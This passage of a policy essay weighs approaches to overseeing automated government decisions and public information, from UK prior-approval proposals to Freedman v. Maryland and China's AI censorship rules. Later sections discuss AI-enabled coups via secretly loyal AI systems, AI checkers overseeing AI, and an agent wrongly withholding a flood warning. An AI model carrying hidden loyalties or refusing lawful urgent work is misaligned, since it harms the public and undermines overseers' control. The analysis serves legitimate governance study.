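Some of these roles conflict. If the agency employs Marta to add friction, she should work slowly, but if it wants her to stop a malfunctioning system, she has to act fast. If it mainly wants someone to hold responsible, it need not give her the time or information to correct anything. If the agency never states her role, it cannot tell whether she is succeeding.

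Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, paying attention to its technical design, the people in it and the organisation around them. They find precedents in the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as a bad example. They take no side on whether people or algorithms should make decisions, partly, they say, because they generally cannot agree with each other.

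In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux draws on democratic theory to argue that institutions should expect overseers to fail. Democracies hold regular elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions because some officials will be incompetent or badly motivated, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones. Laux would design the oversight of AI on the same assumption. Crick reads him as shifting attention to the institution around the reviewer, whose competence, incentives and capacity determine whether her oversight is "substantive or ceremonial". In Marta's office, a colleague might reread a random sample of the orders she signed, without knowing which ones the agency already suspects.

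### A British proposal for prior approval

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended turning much of this approach into law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), appeared on September 14 after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. On automated decisions, the committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. According to Crick, it wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output.

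British regulators mostly act too late to prevent harm. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that they cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. Computer Weekly reported that the communications, data protection and equality regulators have no power to approve or refuse new AI products. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to pharmaceuticals, saying that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator.

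The committee mainly proposes an AI Bill with obligations that increase with risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that systems posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Using AI to plan a social event or do simple administrative work would face lighter rules. An independent statutory body would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish violations. Developers would also have duties, because the committee thinks they can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their products.

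A system that orders the removal of web pages could well count as high-risk under such a law, but a chatbot is harder to classify. The committee focused on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, and a chatbot that misinforms everyone equally about a benefit might not look especially dangerous by those standards.

The inquiry also heard an argument against a new regime. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness said that existing laws on data protection, equality and human rights apply to AI just as they do to older statistical methods, and that public bodies mainly need the skills to apply them. But those legal duties do not give a regulator the power to inspect a system before launch, and the committee was concerned about that gap.

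The government had until November 14 to respond, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on December 1, complains to the prime minister that no response had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also notes that the deadline passed "with no commitments". In September, the AI minister had told a different parliamentary committee by letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Prior approval is therefore still only a recommendation in Britain.

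### Approval and its aftermath in German agencies

Public bodies already have some experience of approving software before launch, and it is not entirely encouraging. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) to learn whether existing procedures were adequate for AI agents.

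The interviewees described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at certain points, such as when a project involved a new type of data or moved from prototype to wider use. Oversight largely stopped after approval. Well-established controls generally existed only where the law required them, and only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

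Relations between project teams and the units that checked them were often adversarial. Some officials said they had reduced the scope of a project or censored themselves before asking for approval. This is a drawback of building distrust into an institution, as Laux recommends, because a team that expects conflict has a reason to reveal less. Officials reported better results from steering groups where legal and technical specialists worked together on the project. Banks (2026) likewise argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, not only on the match between a system and its designated overseer.

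Schmitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents would make the existing weaknesses worse. An agent may take too many actions across too many departments for a central unit to discuss each one, so the departments that use it would have to do much of the supervising. But their staff are already busy, often have limited digital skills, and tend to see extra monitoring as a burden. The researchers would therefore also keep some central oversight.

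The interviews were about oversight of digital projects in general, so the conclusion about agents is an inference. All six officials had taken a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Still, the danger they describe also applies to Green's proposal. An agency can put so much effort into winning approval that it has little left for the work that comes after.

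### A fault at eight in the morning

Suppose a city council approves an automatic flood-warning system after a year of tests and public meetings. Two years later, branches jam a river gauge, which then reads three metres too high, and the software tells 40,000 people to leave their homes. Before approving the system, the council could have asked how it treats implausible readings, but it could not have known that branches would jam the gauge.

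Supporters of institutional oversight can reply that approval should cover the response to faults as well as the software. The council could refuse permission until the agency names a duty officer for every hour of the week, gives her authority to cancel an alert, and shows in a drill that she can do it within two minutes. It could also require monthly reports and a new review after any major change. These conditions would make a quick correction much more likely, but it would still depend on the duty officer noticing the fault and acting.

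Deciding what counts as a major change is also difficult. In the German agencies, a new feature or type of data would prompt another review. A chatbot's behaviour can also change when its supplier updates the model, without any action by the government. Requiring a public vote on every update would leave the agency using old software that may have old security flaws, but without any further votes, the system in use may no longer be the one the council approved. A practical compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of test questions after each update and hold a full review only when the answers change significantly.

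Approval is slow even without updates, and the harm from waiting depends on the system. While a council debates Marta's classifier, some fake advertisements stay online, though inspectors can keep removing them by hand. Delaying a good flood-warning system by a year could lead to deaths. Green limits his procedure to high-stakes uses, and the British committee would ease the rules for low-risk ones, but a flood warning is plainly high-stakes, so neither limit helps. Letting the system run temporarily in a small area, with officials approving each message, might shorten the wait.

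Regulators are also short of staff. The British committee listed their limited resources and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections, and the human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe (2026) has called for enough funding for oversight authorities to match the technical scale of AI. But checking every output takes even more staff. Ten auditors working on Marta's classifier for three months would use 30 person-months of labour, while the 42 officials needed to read its drafts would use 42 every month. However, auditors need rarer skills, and a regulator might have hundreds of systems to examine.

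The council could try to guard against a jammed gauge by requiring an official to review any alert based on a sudden jump before the software sends it. That rule would have prevented the false evacuation, but it would also delay the warning in a real flash flood, because the water rises suddenly then too.

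## The case for automatic action with correction afterwards

Supporters of automatic action would let the software send a flood warning at once and have people cancel it if it proves false. If the river really has risen three metres, an official who spends ten minutes checking the gauge delays the evacuation by ten minutes. Supporters accept that some warnings will be false, but they think waiting can do more harm, and they point out that officials make mistakes too.

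### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

A rough calculation shows when to wait. Let p be the chance that an alert is genuine, D the harm that a delay for checking causes if it is, F the harm of a false alert, and c the share of false alerts that a reviewer would catch. Acting first is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × c × F

Suppose four out of five flood alerts are genuine and a reviewer catches nine out of ten false ones. Issuing alerts before review is then better if a ten-minute delay in a real flood does more than 22.5% of the harm of a false evacuation. The case for acting first is stronger if the reviewer also sometimes blocks genuine alerts. The same delay would remove almost all the value of an earthquake warning but almost none of the value of a flood forecast issued a day ahead, so an official should check the forecast.

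Someone has to decide, in numbers, how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) point out in *Regulating by Robot* that agencies can often build this ratio into a machine-learning system. Officials usually leave such moral judgments vague, and Coglianese and Lehr ask who should have the power to set the ratio and whether the public should be involved.

In their own example of fast action, software at the American pipeline regulator could read remote sensors, predict that a section of pipeline was about to fail and order the operator's system to shut it off, potentially without human involvement. Los Angeles already had an automated system of this general kind for its traffic lights, and no official decided when a particular light turned red or could really explain why it did. A traffic light is a very simple public message, and few drivers would want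 someone to approve each change.

Even when there is no emergency, there can be too many cases for people to check each one before the system acts. In early 2022 the US tax authority had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to work through it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022).

Agencies under this kind of pressure may keep a human step but leave little time for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. Software recommends an outcome, and a human referee signs the decision if she agrees. If she disagrees, she has to revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. A supporter of automatic action could say that this plan automates most of the decision,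 so Nevada might do better to have referees look for errors afterwards.

### Software compared with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that agencies should compare software with the people who do the work now, not with an ideal official who is never tired and has read the whole file. Their companion paper, *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), cites research in which judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race and rulings on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Groups do not reliably correct such errors, and often exaggerate biases that their members share.

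The paper also reports large potential gains from software. One study estimated that algorithms could reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. Another found that better targeting of inspections could increase the number of water polluters identified by as much as 600%. Both figures are projections of what agencies could achieve. Agencies can also check the results of both tasks later, for example by seeing whether an inspector finds a violation. But whether a page counts as an advertisement for fake medicine depends on a definition that someone has to choose. None of these studies tested software that warns the public, blocks pages or answers citizens' questions.

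Coglianese and Lai think an agency should automate a task only if it can state its goal precisely and has relevant, current data. It should then show that the tool improves on the existing process. A flood alert could meet these conditions if the river has long records, but "remove harmful pages" is too vague a goal.

Supporters of automatic action add that one shared system may be easier to repair than the habits of many officials. If thirty inspectors misread quotations as offers, their manager has to retrain all thirty, whereas developers can correct one classifier for the whole country. However, a fault in that classifier affects everyone until somebody finds it.

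Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that people who compare machines with flawed humans overlook what is lost when a machine takes over, and that automation can distract from the moral issues in a decision. This objection matters more for removals than for earthquake alerts, because detecting an earthquake takes no moral judgment.

American law may leave more room for automatic decisions than one might expect. Courts judge whether a procedure is fair by weighing its error rate, the private interests at stake and the cost to the government, a test the Supreme Court set in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, argue that software should do well on this test because it can reduce both errors and costs. They also answer the objection that an agency cannot legally delegate its powers to a machine. Courts distrust delegation to private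 parties because those parties may serve their own interests, they argue, but an algorithm has none and needs a clearly specified goal.

The second argument suits the prediction software of 2017 better than today's chatbots. GOV.UK Chat depends on a model that a private company trained, and the instruction to protect "reputational safety" is far from mathematically precise. Coglianese and Lehr treat legality as only one test. They also want neutral statistical experts to examine important systems, because a person with a complaint can't be expected to find an algorithm's flaws without help.

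### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a person decide, although he begins with a case that seems to count against his view. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

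Huq first asks what such a right would require. People design every algorithm and choose its data, so a right to any human involvement would be satisfied automatically. To have any effect, the right must require human judgment after the software has classified a particular person. He then considers four possible justifications for it.

- Accuracy: for tasks that both can do, machines will often make fewer errors overall than most people, so a concern for accuracy may favour the machine.
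- Participation and giving reasons: people may want to take part in decisions about them, but the law doesn't always guarantee this in person. Most criminal defendants, for example, act through lawyers.
- The quality of the decision: critics say that software ignores the individual and gives no proper reasons. Huq replies that officials also rely on generalisations, and that many government actions come without any explanation.
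- Wider effects on society: automation may strengthen the state, but scattered individuals who each demand a human decision are unlikely to restore the balance.

He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he describes the indignity of having a powerful stranger examine one's flaws, perhaps hurriedly or with dislike. Some benefit claimants might therefore prefer to have a machine decide their case.

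Insisting on human decisions can make results worse. Huq notes that Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and returned to human judgment, which found far fewer. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a broader tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally perform better. Public demand for a human check is therefore weak evidence that the check improves results.

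Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. He leaves most of the details for later work. He limits machine decisions to high-volume tasks with enough historical data and no ethical component. Deciding whether an article about the health ministry is dangerous misinformation or fair criticism would fall outside these limits.

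Automation makes state power easier to use, and Huq accepts that a human step might be justified as a brake, giving armed drones as his example. This concession is especially important for censorship, because Marta's regulator can issue only as many orders as its officials can read. If the software issued them alone, a minister who wanted 200,000 removals a day instead of 2,000 would need to do little more than lower its threshold. Huq treats the need for a brake as a reason to keep people in particular processes, not as the basis for a right that every individual holds.

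Some people who care about human control have also lost faith in the right to a human decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the GDPR's version of this right, Article 22, has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other legal mechanisms to support human agency.

### AI for the people who oversee agencies

If agencies act first, courts, legislators and the public have to find any mistakes afterwards, with little time or technical knowledge. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that AI should help them. He argues that American government has been in a trap since 1887, because agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow. Judges have therefore mostly checked whether an agency followed the right procedure, which produces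 delay and paperwork. A recent change to one number in an air-quality standard took three years and attracted 700,000 comments.

Caputo would use language models to make such records easier to examine. A citizen could ask a chatbot how a proposed rule affects her and get an answer with links to the evidence. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions determine a cost estimate, and see how the result changes under different ones. He also proposes three legal rules:

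- Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would record the system's purpose, tests, monitoring, changes and responsible officials.
- An update would require public notice if it materially changed the results, the reasoning, the groups affected or the system's basic design. Marta's regulator would have to give notice if a new version doubled the orders against news sites.
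- Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had followed a defined audit procedure, including independent verification. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw.

Caputo believes agencies could build the basic arrangement with existing technology, after testing it for each use. Language models can already summarise long documents and link to sources, but he reports no trial showing that these tools helped judges or legislators catch more government errors. The three legal rules are proposals. In a further step, which he describes as speculative, researchers would inspect an AI system's internal workings to verify that it pursues its lawful goals, and other AI systems would check every decision it makes.

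The plan depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of government. Caputo expects this because checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it, and because auditors can reuse a good test. He has not measured it, and he says that if audit costs rise in step with complexity, the dossier only adds paperwork and his proposal fails.

Caputo also warns of "propaganda risk" in public information. An agency whose chatbot explains its own proposals could stress the advantages and play down the drawbacks without saying anything false. Caputo would require the agency to present credible alternatives, let an independent body examine samples of the answers, and allow people to sue. But he ranks a website chatbot that answers common questions as less risky than a system that refuses benefits. That ranking may understate the risk when a government's chatbot is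 many people's main source of information about the government.

### What has to follow an automatic decision

Automatic action is defensible only if someone can find and correct the mistakes. The system must record each output, along with the data and software version that produced it, or nobody can tell who received a wrong answer after an update. Someone also has to detect faults quickly. Caputo suggests monitoring for changes in a system's performance, with thresholds that trigger a review, and Huq recommends frequent audits.

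The correction must reach the people who received the mistake. A phone network can send a cancellation to the area that got the false alert, although some people will have left by then. GOV.UK Chat has registered users, so the government could in principle notify everyone who received a wrong answer about benefits. To do that, it would have to keep a record of who asked what, which many users might not want.

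The last requirement is redress. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. Someone who only read a chatbot's wrong answer has no decision to challenge, but a department could accept the chatbot's log as grounds for backdating her claim. Such help should not depend on influence. Levesque (2024) describes "analog privilege" in content moderation, where most people get bulk automated decisions and a select few get human review.

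Courts would also need to adjust their remedies. Caputo suggests that when a mass decision system is found unlawful, judges might leave its decisions in force while the agency fixes the system, because cancelling millions of benefit rulings could hurt people whose cases were sound. If a court left faulty removal orders in force, lawful pages would stay offline while the agency fixed the system.

### Errors that a correction cannot reach

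Correcting errors afterwards works when an agency can find the error and reverse the harm, as when it repays a withheld benefit with interest. Some harm cannot be reversed, such as a car crash during a false evacuation or flood damage that occurs before a late warning arrives. Other errors may never be found, because an agency will not restore a missing page if nobody knows it is gone.

Supporters can reply that human checking also causes irreversible harm. If an official holds back a genuine alert for ten minutes, people permanently lose that time to act. This is a good argument for automatic earthquake and flash flood alerts, but it does little to justify automatically removing old web pages.

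AI could help a legislature find pages missing from an agency's website by comparing the site with an archived copy each night. The legislature would need its own archive, because a tool that searches only the records an agency supplies cannot find what the agency left out. Finding missed warnings also requires outside evidence. An alert log doesn't include floods the system failed to detect, so a checker has to compare the log with rainfall data or emergency calls.

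Machine checkers are also less useful if they share the faults of the system they check. Imagine a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 2,000 are wrong. A second model that catches 90% of the errors would leave 200. But if half the errors come from an outdated official page that both models rely on, the second model will miss all 1,000 of those and 100 of the others, leaving 1,100. Buying the checker from a different company would not help, since the fault is in the page.

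Caputo accepts that AI overseers may introduce their own errors and biases, but says the alternative is often no review at all. The risk is smaller if the overseer uses different evidence from the model it checks, and if people read a random sample of the answers that both models approved. Auditors can also plant known errors to see whether the overseer finds them.

A government could let the software block pages immediately but make each order expire after 24 hours unless an official confirmed it. A public notice at the blocked address could give the reason and explain how to complain. Fake advertisements would disappear quickly, and any order that nobody had time to read would lapse. But 24 hours can be too long if the page is a newspaper's report on the government and the election is the next day.

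## The case for political command and the case for divided control

Any control that lets officials repair public information also lets them damage it. An official who can unblock a newspaper's report the night before an election can also leave it blocked until the polls close. A duty officer might cancel a flood alert because a jammed gauge triggered it, or because an evacuation would ruin the tourist season. In either case, people outside the agency see only that the alert was cancelled.

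The override is therefore a power over what the public knows. Supporters of political command would give this power to the country's leaders, while supporters of divided control would let those leaders use it only with the agreement of a body they cannot dismiss.

### The mandate of elected leaders

Suppose voters elect a government that promised to clear fake medicine advertisements from the web. Marta, who reviews the drafts, considers the policy heavy-handed and rejects half of them, while the company that supplies the classifier has trained it to ignore some categories of page. The minister has to defend the results in parliament and can lose her seat over them. Neither Marta nor the company was elected, so if either can block the policy, they can overrule a government that has a mandate for it.

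In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made a similar argument part of constitutional law. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although a statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court struck down that restriction. It relied on James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which every officer depends on the president and the president depends on the community. It also quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". For example, if five commissioners share control of an alert system and it fails, each can blame the others.

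The majority also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, reasoning that officials the president cannot control often become more subservient to Congress. The Court voted 6–3 and explicitly overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Earlier in the case, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", the BBC reported in *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

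The decision concerns only whom a president may fire, so it does not make an unlawful order lawful. It also leaves open whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Court has also upheld an injunction against Trump's removal of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The ABA Journal reported that Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, called that ruling "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch".

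Automation also worries supporters of political command. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that automation threatens the accountability Trump's voters wanted. It counts 3,611 uses of AI in the federal government's April 2026 inventory, about half of them deployed or in pilot. A president can dismiss an official who keeps misinforming the public, but replacing a model may mean ending a contract and rebuilding the services that depend on the model.

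AI could also give leaders far more control than they have ever had. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, notes that one president cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, many of whom can delay or quietly reinterpret an order. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against his preferences, and even produce a presidential "opinion" on organic food labels. Rozenshtein faults the theory that election by the whole nation is what makes executive decisions legitimate, because it implies that this degree of control would be the height of democratic accountability, a conclusion he finds absurd. He thinks the friction from professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects people from tyranny.

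The argument from the mandate has a particular weakness when AI controls public information. Voters can punish a minister for a failed flood warning only if they learn that it failed. If the minister decides what information people get about the flood from the official website and chatbot, she controls part of the evidence they will use to judge her.

American constitutional law does little to prevent this, because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Rozenshtein imagines a 2027 scandal in which a White House system messages an anxious parent about threats to police funding and her neighbour, a law student, about a partisan witch-hunt. He also cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose "Smart Propaganda System" monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies.

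### Party control of language models in China

The Chinese Communist Party, which does not base its claim to rule on competitive elections, treats control of information as part of national security and therefore as the business of the party-state. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traces how this doctrine shapes AI. Official policy requires AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and safety includes the stability of the regime. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI require companies to find and suppress material that threatens the state's hold on power, makes the country look bad or upsets public order.

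The Politburo, the Party's leading decision-making body, sets the direction. At a study session on governing the internet on November 28, 2025, it embraced AI as one of the tools, according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*. Below the Politburo, the Cyberspace Administration and the market regulator oversee a standards committee, TC260, which turns political priorities into tests that engineers can run.

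China applies much of its political control over generative AI before the public can use a model. Its standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, requires developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable information". They must then check at least 4,000 items by hand from each body of training data, and at least 96% must pass. If software does the sampling, the threshold rises to 98%. Developers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk. Before public release, a model must pass a government security assessment and be registered.

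Companies also use AI to censor what people post. The software scans huge volumes of material, flags possible violations and deletes banned content within seconds. The law requires companies to censor their own services, so smaller firms buy censorship tools from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Private companies thus compete to meet the state's aims more cheaply.

Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that companies still need people for the cultural and political judgment that the software lacks, though the researchers expect this need to shrink. Commercial models are also weak in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which bring in little money, so the state supports the development of models that can monitor these languages.

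The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the research, which draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of the models. The documents are good evidence of what agencies and companies want, but weaker evidence of how accurately the censorship works. Even a deletion made within seconds may be wrong by the censor's own standards.

China's censors nonetheless come close to meeting the five conditions for stepping in. They have authority, trained reviewers, fast controls and strong reasons to use them. But no body outside the Party's control can overrule the censors. A defender could say that unified command stops dangerous rumours quickly in a disaster, but officials may mistake a true warning for a rumour. Police in Wuhan did so in January 2020, when they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for alerting colleagues to what turned out to be COVID-19.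 The case did not involve AI, but faster software would only have helped the police find his message sooner.

### Two keys

Divided control means that at least two bodies must agree before certain actions take effect. A minister might propose removing a news article, but a court would have to approve the removal. An electoral commission could have the same power over a chatbot's answers about voting. An independent broadcaster might have no veto but still be able to publish a warning that the government had withheld. Each of these bodies would need its own budget and direct access to the system's logs, or the minister could cut off its money or evidence.

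Suppose a removal needs approval from two keyholders, each of whom would approve one in five wrongful removals. If they judge independently, only 4% of wrongful removals would get past both. If the same minister appointed them and they think alike, the figure could stay close to 20%, so a second signature from the same office adds little protection.

Requiring both keys causes delays. If each keyholder is independently out of reach 5% of the time, at least one will be out of reach 9.75% of the time. That delay is acceptable for an old web page, but not for a flood warning. It is better to let either keyholder send a warning, because both will be out of reach only 0.25% of the time. Requiring both keys to cancel a warning would make it harder for a politician to suppress a genuine alert, but it would also keep people out of their homes longer after a false one.

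The two bodies may also disagree. Two days before a vote, for example, a minister and an electoral commission might dispute what a chatbot should tell people about identity documents. If the chatbot keeps its old answer in the meantime, whoever prefers that answer can win by refusing to agree to a new one. Requiring the chatbot to show only the text of the law during a dispute would reduce this advantage, but many readers would find the text hard to use.

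Critics also object to giving unelected people a veto. Commission members have political opinions, and voters cannot remove them. Fixed terms and published reasons help. Parliament could also keep the power to overrule the commission by an open vote, so that elected politicians have the last word but cannot use it secretly. In the United States, *Slaughter* makes it much harder to protect members of an executive commission from dismissal, which is a reason to give the second key to a court.

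### How *Freedman v. Maryland* limits a censor

American courts worked out rules for this kind of divided control long before the internet. In 1962, Maryland was one of four states that still censored films, and a cinema had to submit every film except newsreels to a board before showing it. Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland* recounts that Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, tested the law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak*, an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution, without submitting it to the board. Maryland conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but its courts still convicted him.

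The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because of the board's procedure. States could still demand films in advance, a power the Court had accepted in principle four years earlier. But the board had no deadline. If it rejected a film, the owner had to seek a second examination, then go to court and prove that the film was lawful, and he could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave a timetable, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Few owners would fight that long over one film, so the board's opinion was often final in practice.

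The Court also saw a danger in the job itself. "Because the censor's business is to censor", he may care less about free expression than an independent judge would. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. There were only three, and owners probably appealed only when they had a good chance, so this does not reveal how often the board was wrong overall. To be valid, the Court held, a system of this kind needs three safeguards:

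1. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The owner need not prove that it does.
2. Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Until the court decides, any restraint may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly, because even a temporary refusal can frighten an owner into giving up.

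The U.S. Supreme Court did not set a specific number of days, but it offered New York's procedure for obscene books as a model. That procedure provided for a hearing one day after the parties had set out their dispute, and the judge had to rule within two days of it. Three years later, the Court applied the test in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* and rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the censor went to court.

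Under the same rule, Marta's regulator could not order the cancer charity to take down its page and then wait for a complaint. It would have to ask a judge for the order and show that the page sold pills. A temporary block that expired after 24 hours would meet part of the test, but an official alone could not make it permanent.

The rule would also limit how much the regulator could remove. If the classifier drafted 2,000 orders a day and a judge needed 15 minutes for each, the court would need about 63 judges working eight hours a day. A minister who had promised voters a cleaner internet would see this as obstruction by the judiciary. A defender of *Freedman* could answer that the rule should prevent mass removal without a hearing, and that the regulator should begin with its clearest and most harmful cases.

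*Freedman* protects people who want to show something that the state wants to suppress, but it offers much less protection when the government changes its own material. The Pentagon was the only publisher of the pages it removed, and a user whose chatbot leaves out an awkward fact, unlike a cinema owner, has no film to show. A legislature could fill this gap, for example by letting an independent archivist challenge deletions in court.

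### Governments that need fewer willing staff

A court that orders a page restored needs somebody to carry out the order, and leaders likewise depend on soldiers, clerks and technicians who may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove leaders' dependence on others and let a very small group seize power. They warn that leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, that someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later use, or that a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. They propose remedies including rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to advanced capabilities.

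No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a government needs. Controlling public information would require replacing far fewer people. A minister who wants to rewrite 50,000 official pages overnight currently needs a web team, and any member might refuse or call a journalist. With capable AI agents, she might need only one administrator. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI could act before courts could issue an injunction, leaving injured citizens to seek a remedy afterwards. They also worry that an AI system could act online without revealing that it belonged to the government.

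Reluctant staff are an uneven safeguard, however, because their resistance depends on the conscience of whoever holds the job. Officials have carried out many abuses without protest, and those who do resist can delay lawful reforms as well as unlawful orders.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

If software takes over the work of officials, designers could also give it the officials' duty to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should decline such orders and should not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. It calls agents that obey their superiors without these limits "AI henchmen".

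O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Under present American law, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. The medical staff acted on a false note, and the state may be immune, which would leave him with no remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the law should keep agents out of such posts unless their developers can show that they reliably follow the law.

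One argument for having AI follow the law rather than a company's own ethical code is that a legislature enacted the criminal code, whereas nobody voted to give a vendor the veto it gains by training a model to refuse whatever the vendor considers immoral. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that laws, unlike morality, come from a limited set of written sources and have courts to settle disputes about them.

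The proposal still asks a machine to judge what the law means. Raw ability may not be the main difficulty. The workshop report notes that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Authority is harder. *Law-Following AI* raises most of the problems itself:

- An agent that relied on its own reading could reach eccentric conclusions and act on them everywhere. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. It would also need instructions not to count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence.
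- The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. An agent that rejected one would be overruling the person whom *Slaughter* puts in charge.
- A single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first.
- Strict testing could delay useful systems and leave the government less able to do its job.

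Participants at the workshop also asked whether an agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, and whether people would tolerate perfect obedience to laws that officials have always applied with some leniency. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines how something can have legal duties without being a legal person, and points to a Spanish category of entities without legal personality.

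A wrongful refusal can also do harm. An agent might hold back a flood warning because it misreads a privacy law that protects phone numbers. Someone would need the authority to overrule it within minutes, and that person could also overrule a justified refusal. Requiring a second body's consent would make misuse of this authority harder, but it would also delay urgent decisions.

The proposal has a more basic limit when applied to public information. Law-following agents restrain leaders who break the law, but not those whose laws already allow them to mislead people. In China, an agent that followed the law would delete posts that harm the national image. In the United States, a president could lawfully tell a chatbot to present his record in the best possible light, as long as no statute forbade it.

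### Banning some uses outright

Another answer is to give nobody the power. U.S. Supreme Court Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, agreed with the result in *Freedman* but thought the three safeguards could not make film censorship constitutional, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". Maryland then amended its law to provide prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the board. Douglas objected again in a later dissent, arguing that even a quick challenge takes the cinema owner's time and money.

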